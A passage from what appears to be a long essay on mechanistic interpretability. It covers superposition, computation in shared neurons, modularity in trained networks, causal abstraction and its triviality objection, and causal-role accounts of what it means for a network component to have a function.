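where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. If all three features have an importance of 1, dropping one of them costs 1. Storing all three in a triangle costs 6 × (1/2)² = 1.5, so a linear network does better by dropping one. With the ReLU and only one active feature, however, the negative overlaps cost nothing, and the triangle costs 0.

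Sparser features are less likely to be active at the same time. If each of the three is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, then about 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 43%, and the triangle becomes a poor way to store them. Larger networks can store more features, since the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

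These experiments show that superposition can occur in a neural network, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are weak evidence of superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that a network computing in superposition must have polysemantic neurons, but a network can also have them without superposition. Both neurons in the sum-and-difference network respond to both inputs, for example, even though two features fit in two dimensions without superposition. Barez and colleagues report that many discovered features have a more specific meaning than individual neurons and that some causally influence behaviour. This is also weak evidence of superposition, because such features could lie at an angle to the neurons without being in superposition.

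Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say it remains unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful. They also report evidence that at least some models do not represent every concept as a direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that assuming linearity will give only a partial understanding of a nonlinear network. So there may be spread-out structures that neither of the worked examples describes.

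### Does "distributed" just mean "seen in the wrong basis"?

The distributed structure in the sum-and-difference network is only a local one described with the wrong axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each input its own direction, and we could rebuild the network with one neuron per input without changing its behaviour. Someone might argue that the same is true of distributed structures in general.

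For the triangle the reply fails, because a two-dimensional space has room for only two independent directions and the network uses three.

A defender of the reply could allow a dictionary, a list of more directions than there are dimensions, instead of requiring a basis, and could also make the removal nonlinear. To delete feature 1, we read it with the ReLU and subtract ReLU(w₁ · h) w₁ from the activations. If feature 1 is off, the reading is zero, so we subtract nothing and leave features 2 and 3 unchanged, even when both are active. This works much better than deleting a direction, but it isn't perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both active, subtracting feature 1 raises the reading of feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.75.

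I think this is a good answer to the practical problem, but it gives up the original claim. A basis gives each point only one set of coordinates, but a dictionary allows many, so we have to assume that few features are active to choose among them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger one with a neuron for each feature. In their picture, the features are separate in the larger network but still share dimensions in the real one.

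Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such dictionaries in trained models, with mixed results. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionaries also aren't unique. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the versions. This is a problem if there is one correct dictionary, but it matters much less if different levels of detail suit different purposes.

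### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. A network can also use the same neurons for many computations at once, which researchers call computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest construction. Its network receives m features, each on or off, and must compute for every pair whether both are on.

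The obvious design uses one neuron per pair of features, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires if at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether A and B are both on, they average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both.

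For example, suppose three neurons are connected to {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}. If only A and B are on, all three neurons have a value of 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are on, the first neuron still has a value of 1, so the average is 1/3 instead of 0. With 100 such neurons, two of which are connected to C, the error is only 0.02.

Hänni and colleagues require a fixed weighted sum of the neurons to give each answer to within a small error ε on every input:

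|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

Here a(x) is the vector of neuron values, f(x) is the correct answer and r holds the weights for reading that answer from a(x). If the number of active features stays below a fixed limit, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. The construction also works when the inputs are in superposition, but it then needs more neurons.

In a network like this, the computation of "A and B" is a structure with no neurons of its own. Removing the neuron connected to {A, B, C} weakens the answers for "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C", so each row of the table of effects contains many small entries. Changing the basis can't fix this if there are more pairs than neurons, for the same reason it couldn't fix the triangle.

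It is less clear where the structure is. Hänni and colleagues prove that the same answers can almost certainly be read out of a wide enough layer with *random* weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar result for a small network trained on this task. Each answer was a dense combination of many neurons, and freezing the first layer at random values led to much the same pattern. A random layer makes almost any simple function of a few features readable, but it would be absurd to say that it achieves them all. The working definition avoids that conclusion by requiring something later in the network to use the answer. The structure for "A and B" therefore includes both the neurons and the weights that read the answer from them.

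These results concern on-off features and very large networks, and they show what is possible rather than what trained models do. Elhage and colleagues did find that a small trained network could compute absolute values in superposition, but Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have studied computation in superposition much less than storage.

### Near-decomposability, decomposition and localisation

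Scientists often assume that a complex system can be divided into nearly independent parts. The economist Herbert Simon made this assumption precise in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, while the whole building takes days.

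Let r(i, j) be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. If we put these rates in a table with the cubicles grouped by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, for instance through the average temperature of the next room.

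His table records how parts affect one another, while the table of effects records how parts affect functions, so parts can look separate in one table but not in the other. In the sum-and-difference network, the two neurons don't interact, but removing either one damages both functions.

Near-decomposability can also fail in ways that matter for neural networks. Weak links can add up, since 1,000 connections of strength 0.01 that push in the same direction have a combined strength of 10. In a single pass through a feedforward network, the parts have no time to settle separately before they exchange information, so the contrast between the short run and the long run has no obvious counterpart. One part may also have strong links to everything else. Simon had to treat consumption as a special case in economics because it is strongly linked to most other sectors, and the residual stream in a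 transformer is in a similar position.

Simon also argued that we should expect hierarchies of parts in nature, because complex systems evolve much faster if they can build on stable intermediate forms. Training may sometimes work like this, with later skills using earlier ones. But the argument is weaker for neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and doesn't need each intermediate part to be stable by itself.

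In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) separate two steps in the search for a mechanism. Decomposition distinguishes the functional and structural components of a system. Localisation assigns responsibility for a specific function to a specific structure. They regard both steps as useful but fallible, because both assume that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchical, which is sometimes false.

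Decomposition fails if the researcher divides the task into steps that the network doesn't use. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. A person might add the digits and carry, but a small transformer learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers with waves. A researcher looking for a component that carries would not have found one.

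Localisation can fail even when the list of functions is right. In the sum-and-difference network, functions can be localised to directions but not to neurons. In the triangle, each feature has a direction, but none has exclusive use of it. Neurons and attention heads may also be the wrong units for trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues report that both respond to unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers.

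### Looking for modules in trained networks

The doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* says that some form of modularity seems necessary for understanding a network as a program with several steps. Olah thinks modularity only makes this easier. Either way, researchers can measure how modular trained networks are.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated networks as graphs, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the edges. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups, aiming for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. They scored each division by its normalised cut:

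n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ)

W is the total weight of the edges leaving group Xᵢ, and vol is the total weight of its neurons' connections. A group whose connections have a total weight of 10, with 4 of that leading outside the group, adds 0.4 to the score. Lower scores mean clearer groups. If connections were spread evenly across 12 equal groups, the score would be about 11.

Uneven weights always produce some grouping, so Filan and colleagues also scored copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers all had clearer groups than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks were less consistent. Networks trained with dropout, which disables random neurons during training, usually had clearer groups than their shuffled versions, but most versions of a mid-sized network trained on small colour photographs did not. An earlier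 study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that five of ten networks trained on such photographs were *less* clustered than all 320 of their shuffled versions. It also describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues also tested whether independent computations produce separate groups of neurons. They put two images side by side and trained some networks to add the two class numbers, which allows a network to process each image separately before combining the results. They trained other networks on pairs of images from the same class, where the network only had to name the class. The addition networks were more clustered than the others when each network was compared with shuffled versions of itself, but not in absolute terms. This modestly supports a link between separate functions and separate groups of neurons.

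But groups of strongly connected neurons may not do anything in particular. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out that modularity in graph theory differs from an engineer's idea of a modular system. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore checked whether the groups had functions. They started from an ideal network in which every subtask is necessary, only one group performs each subtask, and each group performs only one. Such a network would have large entries on the diagonal of its table of effects and zeros everywhere else.

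They had no list of subtasks, so they used importance and coherence as substitutes. A group is important if deleting it lowers the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features. They compared each group found by clustering with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clustered groups were unusually likely to be among the most important, but they were not always more important on average, so many of them may not matter. They were reliably more coherent, though their neurons were not reliably more likely to respond to the same class of image.

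Clustering can also miss functions that are perfectly separable. Every weight in the sum-and-difference network has an absolute value of 1/√2, so the graph is uniform and contains no clusters. The neurons differ only in the signs of their weights, which the method ignores. Finding no clusters is therefore poor evidence that a network has no isolated structures.

### Closing quotes and closing brackets

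Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tested whether similar tasks have similarly compact structures. In both tasks, the model has to find an opening symbol and copy its type to close it. The symbol is a single or double quote mark in one task and a square or curly bracket in the other.

In a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters, the circuit for the quotes task had three edges and the circuit for the brackets task had six. Somani checked both with a solver, a program that either proves a claim for every case in a defined set or returns a counterexample. Both circuits were correct on all 128 possible inputs.

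He then trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with some changes to make it easier to verify, and searched it for circuits. Each search used one set of prompts and ended with a single test on new ones. Everything outside the circuit was set to zero. In the last of three rounds, the quote circuit had 17 edges and got 511 of 512 new prompts right. The bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only after it grew to 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

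Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the model distributes the two behaviours, not from how hard the tasks are. The comparison supports this but exaggerates the gap, because the large bracket circuit had to be perfect. A bracket circuit in the previous round scored 255 out of 256, so much of the extra size may be there to handle rare failures. The search also doesn't rule out a smaller perfect circuit. The results are measurements on test prompts for one model, not proofs.

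The quote circuit isn't fully isolated either. It can do the task almost perfectly without the model's other attention heads, but when Somani removed the circuit's own two heads from the otherwise intact model, the model still got 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right, so it must have had another route to the answer. Removing the whole circuit left 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing, so the other route probably shares parts of the circuit outside those two heads.

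He eventually proved a three-edge quote circuit correct on all 1,280 prompts, after replacing attention heads with short symbolic programs and retuning the programs' output weights. The proof applies to that modified model, so it doesn't show that the original model contained a three-edge circuit.

The nodes in the bracket search were whole heads and MLP blocks, so the 340 edges don't show which worked example the bracket task resembles. If the task has its own directions, spread across many heads, a search over directions could find a compact circuit, as in the sum-and-difference network. If it shares its directions with many other functions, a dictionary might still describe it compactly, but no change of basis would let us remove it without affecting those functions.

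## When a pattern in a network counts as real

Nobody can cut out and inspect a structure that runs through a whole network, so a sceptic might ask whether it exists in the network or only in the analyst's description. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered a similar question about beliefs with a test based on compression. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every element.

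For example, take a string of 1,000 bits that alternates between 0 and 1 except at ten places. Listing the string takes 1,000 bits. We could instead write "alternate, starting with 0" and then give the ten exceptions. Each position takes about 10 bits to specify, so the exceptions take about 100 bits, and the whole description is much shorter than the list. The pattern is therefore real despite its exceptions. A string of 1,000 coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than itself.

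A pattern doesn't need a location to pass this test. A 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix contains a million numbers. If every row is a multiple of the same row, 2,000 numbers are enough to reproduce the matrix, and the pattern runs through every weight. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a debate about linguistics and language models, applies Dennett's idea to grammar, arguing that a linguistic theory can be real even if it doesn't correspond to a hard-coded circuit in a brain or a network. The paper expresses more doubt about whether interpretability research will give clean answers about *which* algorithms are the real ones.

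Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility. A system has structure if describing the process that generates it takes fewer bits than recording our observations of it. A pendulum has structure in this sense because an equation and the starting conditions give its position at every moment.

Compressibility alone doesn't satisfy the working definition, because a compressible pattern may do nothing. If a layer contains 500 identical neurons and the next layer gives them all a weight of zero, we can describe them very briefly, but they have no effect on the output. An untrained network's weights usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, so a short program and one starting number can reproduce millions of them exactly. These weights easily pass Dennett's test, even though the network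 has learned nothing.

A short description may also fail to explain anything. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. They want the steps of an explanation to match the steps of the model, so that the intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer are close to the model's activations, and they call this explanatory faithfulness. The faithfulness scores for the indirect-object circuit measure only behavioural faithfulness, because they compare outputs.

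### Subsets and quotients

There are two ways to shorten a description of a network. In *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner compares them to a chapter of a book and a summary of it. The first chapter gives us its exact words but nothing about the rest of the book, while a summary tells us something about the whole book but not its exact wording. A chapter is like a subset in mathematics, which keeps some elements of a set and drops the others, as {1, 2, 3} does with the whole numbers. A summary is like a quotient, which covers all the elements but treats some of them as equivalent, as when we sort the whole numbers into odd and even.

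A subset explanation covers part of a network in full, and a quotient explanation describes the whole network coarsely. Jenner tentatively links this distinction to the network's behaviour. Explaining one part in full often lets us determine the exact output for some inputs. A coarse description lets us determine something about the output for many inputs, such as that the next word will be a name, but not the exact output.

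He considers most existing work a subset approach. The indirect-object circuit is typical, because it explains a few parts of the model in detail for a narrow class of sentences. Induction heads are also an example, though they matter for a wider range of inputs. Searching for clusters of neurons is a quotient approach, and so is the general idea that an image model detects simple features such as curves in its early layers and combines them into objects later.

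Some research is harder to classify. Researchers found that AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, represents many human chess concepts. This finding is part of a coarse description of how AlphaZero evaluates positions, but it doesn't show how the system uses those concepts. Researchers found the Fourier algorithm for modular addition by studying individual parts of a network, but those parts account for almost everything the network does, so the result is also a very detailed quotient.

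A commenter on the post reversed the analogy. The commenter compared a small part of a network to a quotient on the inputs, because it acts as a simple filter on many different stimuli, and a broad model of the network to a subset, because it holds only for a certain domain of inputs. The commenter's version fits a curve detector, which runs on every image and responds to one property of it. Jenner's version fits the indirect-object circuit, which researchers picked out to explain one kind of sentence. They disagree about the inputs, so the distinction still applies to the network itself.

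A structure spread across neurons is naturally described as a quotient, which groups the network's states and ignores the differences within each group. In the earlier network, whose two neurons hold *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, *a* is half the sum of the two neurons, so the states (4, 2) and (5, 1) both have *a* = 3. To describe how the network stores *a*, we group together all the states with the same sum. No subset of the neurons would give us this grouping. We could also group the states by the seventh decimal place of the first neuron, but that would tell us nothing. A good grouping has to be consistent with what the network goes on to compute, and we need interventions to test that.

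### Intervening and then mapping

Causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. It is a relation between a network and a simple high-level model of it, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to implement a computation. A map τ converts the states of the network into values of the high-level variables. Another map ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if

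τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L is the network, H is the high-level model, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. In other words, intervening and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then intervening.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't tell us where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction adds this information by assigning the high-level variables to non-overlapping groups of neurons. Because trained networks often mix variables across neurons, researchers usually apply an invertible map φ to the activations, then divide up the new coordinates instead.

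The standard test is an interchange intervention, which is patching applied to a variable instead of a component. We run the network on a base input and a source input, replace one variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run, and check whether the output matches the high-level model's prediction.

For example, suppose we think a network adds three numbers as (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with S = *a* + *b* as an intermediate variable. The base input is (1, 2, 3), so S = 3, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), so S = 9. If we swap in the source's S and keep the base's *c*, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Let the network have two neurons and one output:

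h₁ = *a* + *b* + 2*c* and h₂ = *a* + *b* − *c*

y = (2h₁ + h₂)/3

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Source | 21 | 3 | 15 |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 21 | 0 | 14 |
| Base with the source's h₂ | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Base with the source's S | 15 | 6 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron gives the wrong answer. But S = (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 and c = (h₁ − h₂)/3, so we can convert the activations to S and c, change S from 3 to 9, and convert back. The output is then 12, as predicted.

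One success doesn't prove much, especially with this pair of inputs. If the algorithm were *a* + (*b* + *c*), swapping in the source's *b* + *c* would also give 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. A source input of (4, 5, 10) would separate the two hypotheses, because the output should be 16 if the network computes *b* + *c* first and 12 under the original hypothesis. In this network, we can rule out *b* + *c* as a variable in the hidden layer without any swaps. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations, but *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map from the activations could recover *b* + *c*.

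In a trained network, researchers don't know the map φ in advance. Distributed alignment search trains φ, usually a rotation, so that swaps produce the outputs the hypothesis predicts. Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps on new examples that produce the predicted output.

One test case is the hierarchical equality task, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that failed to align this algorithm with groups of neurons in a trained network, but succeeded after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

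### The triviality objection

Philosophers worried about maps like these long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary objects implement every automaton, and John Searle made a related argument in 1992. Putnam's argument needs three premises:

- An object implements an automaton if its physical states map to the automaton's states in such a way that the sequences match.
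- Any grouping of physical states is an acceptable map.
- An ordinary object, such as a rock, passes through a series of physical states without repeating any of them.

Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock goes through s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. We could do the same for any other sequence, so if the premises are true, the rock implements every automaton that runs without inputs.

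David Chalmers replied that the first premise is too weak. The match covers only what the rock actually did, but a computer running a program would also have behaved correctly in situations that never arose. Our definitions of A and B don't ensure that the rock would have followed the automaton's rules if it had started in a different state. Chalmers also required the object to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the automaton's state, and the causal relations among them to mirror the automaton's. Causal abstraction seems to meet both requirements, because the equation has to hold under interventions and each variable needs its own group of coordinates.

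But Chalmers's reply leaves open which maps are acceptable, and the objection returns at that point. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
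- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps that use values from real inputs, as researchers' swaps normally do. Roughly, the proof works because each set of activations identifies the input that produced it, so the map can look up the input and assign whatever value the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the map has to convert the new values back into activations that produce the predicted output, which exist by the third assumption. Because the map carries out the algorithm's computation, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

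The small adding network breaks the second assumption, which is why we could rule out *b* + *c*. Suppose its hidden layer had three neurons that copied *a*, *b* and *c*, and the output neuron added them in one step. To test (*a* + *b*) + *c*, we could use the coordinates *a* + *b*, *b* and *c*. Swapping in the source's sum of 9 while keeping *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 gives the activations (7, 2, 3), and the output is 12. With *a*, *b* + *c* and *c* as coordinates, the network would also pass the test for *a* + (*b* + *c*). It would pass both tests on every pair of inputs without computing either partial sum.

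### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99% of the time. Linear maps matched the network well to the two-step algorithm in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps, built from invertible neural networks, matched it almost perfectly in all three. The variables therefore appeared to be lost in the third layer only when the maps were linear.

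They then tried the same task on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy on a task with only two possible answers. Since the untrained networks had no method for solving the task, the maps must have supplied most of the method.

The results were more extreme for language models. Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters were tested on identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and they scored 100% on untrained models. They scored lower on some small trained models than on the untrained versions, perhaps because late training had made information about the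 input harder to reach.

All three kinds of map scored only about 50% on another algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object into a variable and then works out the answer directly. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the maps in the theorem are strikingly hard to learn, but only the results for this algorithm support that conclusion.

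### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept much of the triviality result. If a map lets us control a network perfectly in an algorithm's terms, they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they think some such claims explain little. A good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and most maps won't. The working definition of structure must require more than implementation, because otherwise an untrained network would contain a structure for almost any algorithm.

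One option is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily use information that a linear map can read, so there is some reason to expect networks to store variables this way. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score followed the model's performance during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. This suggests that the linear map's score reflected something the model had learned. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

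The restriction would wrongly exclude variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. No linear map can separate the positions. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction may exclude few variables in practice, at least so far.

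Linear maps also allow too much. Both maps for the copying network were linear, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem can arise in language models. In a simplified version of its example, a neuron g records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but has no outgoing connections. Another neuron, n, determines the verb: "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" give n = −1.

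We now choose the coordinates p = g and q = n − 2g. For "the man", p = −1 and q = 1. If we swap in the woman's p = 1 and keep q = 1, converting back gives n = q + 2p = 3, so the verb changes to "are". The network seems to use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, even though nothing in it reads g. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can create such parasite features whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

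Few researchers would propose that a model picks plural verbs for women, but some parasite features look plausible. For instance, a model that adds two-digit numbers might store whether to carry a one. A search using rotations did not find this variable in Llama 3.1-8B, which gets about 99% of such sums right. The search succeeded when Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear map acting on just two dimensions. A successful swap removes the carry from 27 + 64, so the model answers 81 instead of 91.

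But deleting those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, as they acknowledge, but they also used the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes it much less likely that they had found a real carry variable. The case also shows why a successful swap should be checked with an ablation.

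We could instead allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. One- and two-layer maps matched the 410-million-parameter model perfectly only later in training, which suggests that the variable became easier to find as the model learned the task.

It is hard to choose a limit on how complex the map can be. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself while a weak one can miss information that is present. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled that debate. A strict limit would wrongly exclude a variable that the network needs several layers to decode. It is safer to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores just as high there, its score on the trained network is not evidence of a learned structure, though the structure may still exist.

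One test of a map is whether it generalises to new inputs, because a map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their map for the indirect-object task scored poorly. Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging work with linear maps, in which locating a model's variables helped predict how it would handle variations on a task. If the task is to judge whether a price falls within a range, a variation might give the price in Turkish lira.

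A map can pass this test and still be spurious. The parasite maps worked on held-out examples because the geometry they exploited was present there too. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues explain that evidence can separate two hypotheses only if some available test would come out differently under each. For example, looking at or weighing two iron filings won't reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, we can't use more data of the same kind to find out which one a direction represents.

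Requiring generalisation would also wrongly exclude narrow structures. Suppose a network has memorised the answers for 50 names and has no method for others. A correct map of those 50 associations would fail on a new name, but so would the network. It is more reasonable to require that a map generalise as far as the network does.

**Description length.** Dennett's test suggests counting the cost of the whole explanation:

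total length = length of the algorithm + length of the map + length of the exceptions

This makes it harder to overlook a complicated map that performs the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a linear map needs 1,000 numbers and leaves 20 exceptions, while a non-linear map needs 100,000 numbers and leaves none. Unless the exceptions need very long descriptions, the linear map gives the shorter explanation.

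Description length can also favour an algorithm that doesn't quite fit the network. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges whether two objects are the same but gets one pair wrong. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm is slightly inaccurate, but it lets us say that the network made a mistake. Such comparisons need a measure of how badly an algorithm fits, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives one from how much mapping and intervening disagree.

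However, a network can use information that can't be described more briefly than by listing it. A thousand random phone numbers that it has memorised follow no general rule, so they have almost no structure in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. But the weights that store a number help to produce it when someone asks for it, so those weights meet the working definition. The length of a description also depends on the language it's written in. A variable that takes one line to describe in terms of directions might take pages in terms of neurons.

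The strictest proposal is to look for divisions in the weights, the activations or the course of training and accept whatever we find, rather than start from human concepts and train a map to find a variable we have chosen. The result might not be interpretable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless it is true. If the conjecture is false, some structures may be real even though nobody can understand them.

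Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows the appeal of this proposal. A small circuit solves the hierarchical equality task with two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair matches, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies the second variable and doesn't depend on the first. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from them, because that pair matches exactly when the two variables are equal. An invertible map can therefore make the circuit look like the two-step algorithm, even though the circuit's own variables compute the answer in one step. To carry out some of the algorithm's interventions, we would have to replace the circuit's rules rather than just change a value.

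The proposal would wrongly exclude structures that we can identify only by their relation to something outside the network. Two directions might have the same internal statistics even though one responds to cats and the other to lorries, so we couldn't define a cat detector without mentioning cats. A network's own terms also aren't always clear, since anyone studying the residual stream still has to choose a basis. Looking for divisions inside the network is still a good way to find candidates that nobody would have thought of.

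## What it means for part of a network to have a function

Under the working definition, a structure has to achieve a function. "Function" here means what it does in biology and engineering, a job that something does within a larger system, such as pumping blood or turning the drum of a washing machine. People who study neural networks also use the word in its mathematical sense, for a rule that gives exactly one output for each input, such as f(x) = 2x.

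### Mappings and jobs

*Machine Learning models as Mathematics* describes machine-learning systems as implementing mathematical functions, which an optimisation procedure fits to the data. This description also applies to any part of a network. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) implements a mathematical function even if the next layer gives its output a weight of zero. Computing a function therefore isn't enough to give a part a role in the network.

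The two senses often appear close together. Kästner and Crook, for example, write both that networks approximate "target functions" and that network components have functional roles. The meaning is clear each time, but it is easy to confuse the two senses and draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose that x₁ is 1 when an image contains pointed ears and x₂ is 1 when it contains whiskers. The neuron above outputs 1 only if both are present. One network might use this output to raise the score for "cat", while another uses it to lower the score for "bird". The neuron implements the same mapping in both networks, but its role differs because it depends on what the rest of the network does with the output.

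The opposite mistake is to infer what each part does from the whole network's input-output mapping. The two earlier algorithms for adding three numbers, (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*), always give the same output, but only the first has a step that computes *a* + *b*.

A mapping also can't go wrong. If the neuron outputs 0 for a photograph of a cat in a hat that hides its ears, 0 is the value of its mapping for that photograph. We can call the output a mistake only if the neuron has the job of detecting cats. Philosophers disagree about what gives a part such a job.

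### Causal-role functions

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, started from the way scientists explain complicated abilities. They break an ability down into simpler ones and show how these combine. For example, we can explain how an assembly line makes a product by listing what each worker or machine can do and the order in which they do it. A worker may be able to do many things, but their function on the line is whichever of these we mention in that explanation.

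His definition has the following form. In a system s, x has the function of φ-ing, relative to an explanation A of how s is able to ψ, if and only if

- x is able to φ in s, and
- A adequately explains how s is able to ψ, partly by appealing to x's ability to φ.

In the indirect-object circuit, s is GPT-2 small and x is a name-mover head. φ is the head's ability to copy a name it attends to, and ψ is the model's ability to complete a sentence with the right name. A is the explanation of ψ in terms of seven classes of heads.

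This is a causal-role function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), also calls it a role function, citing a 2001 paper by the philosopher Carl Craver.

A part can have a causal-role function even if the system doesn't need it. Cummins points out that removing waste from the blood is a function of his left kidney, although his right kidney would normally be enough. Earlier philosophers who tried to define functions as necessary conditions had trouble with cases like this. Similarly, removing one backup name mover head from an intact GPT-2 small may change very little, but the head can still have the function of copying names.

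Cummins gives a second version of the definition for activities of a whole system. His example is a cook following a recipe. Stirring is something the cook does, and its function at one point might be to stop the mixture from sticking to the pot. In the same way, a sequence of steps that involves every neuron can have a causal-role function, so the definition can also apply to spread-out structures.

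An entire network has a causal-role function only relative to a larger system that contains it. A language model might have the function of drafting replies in a company's help desk, but on its own it has no such function, only abilities for us to explain.

### Selected-effect functions

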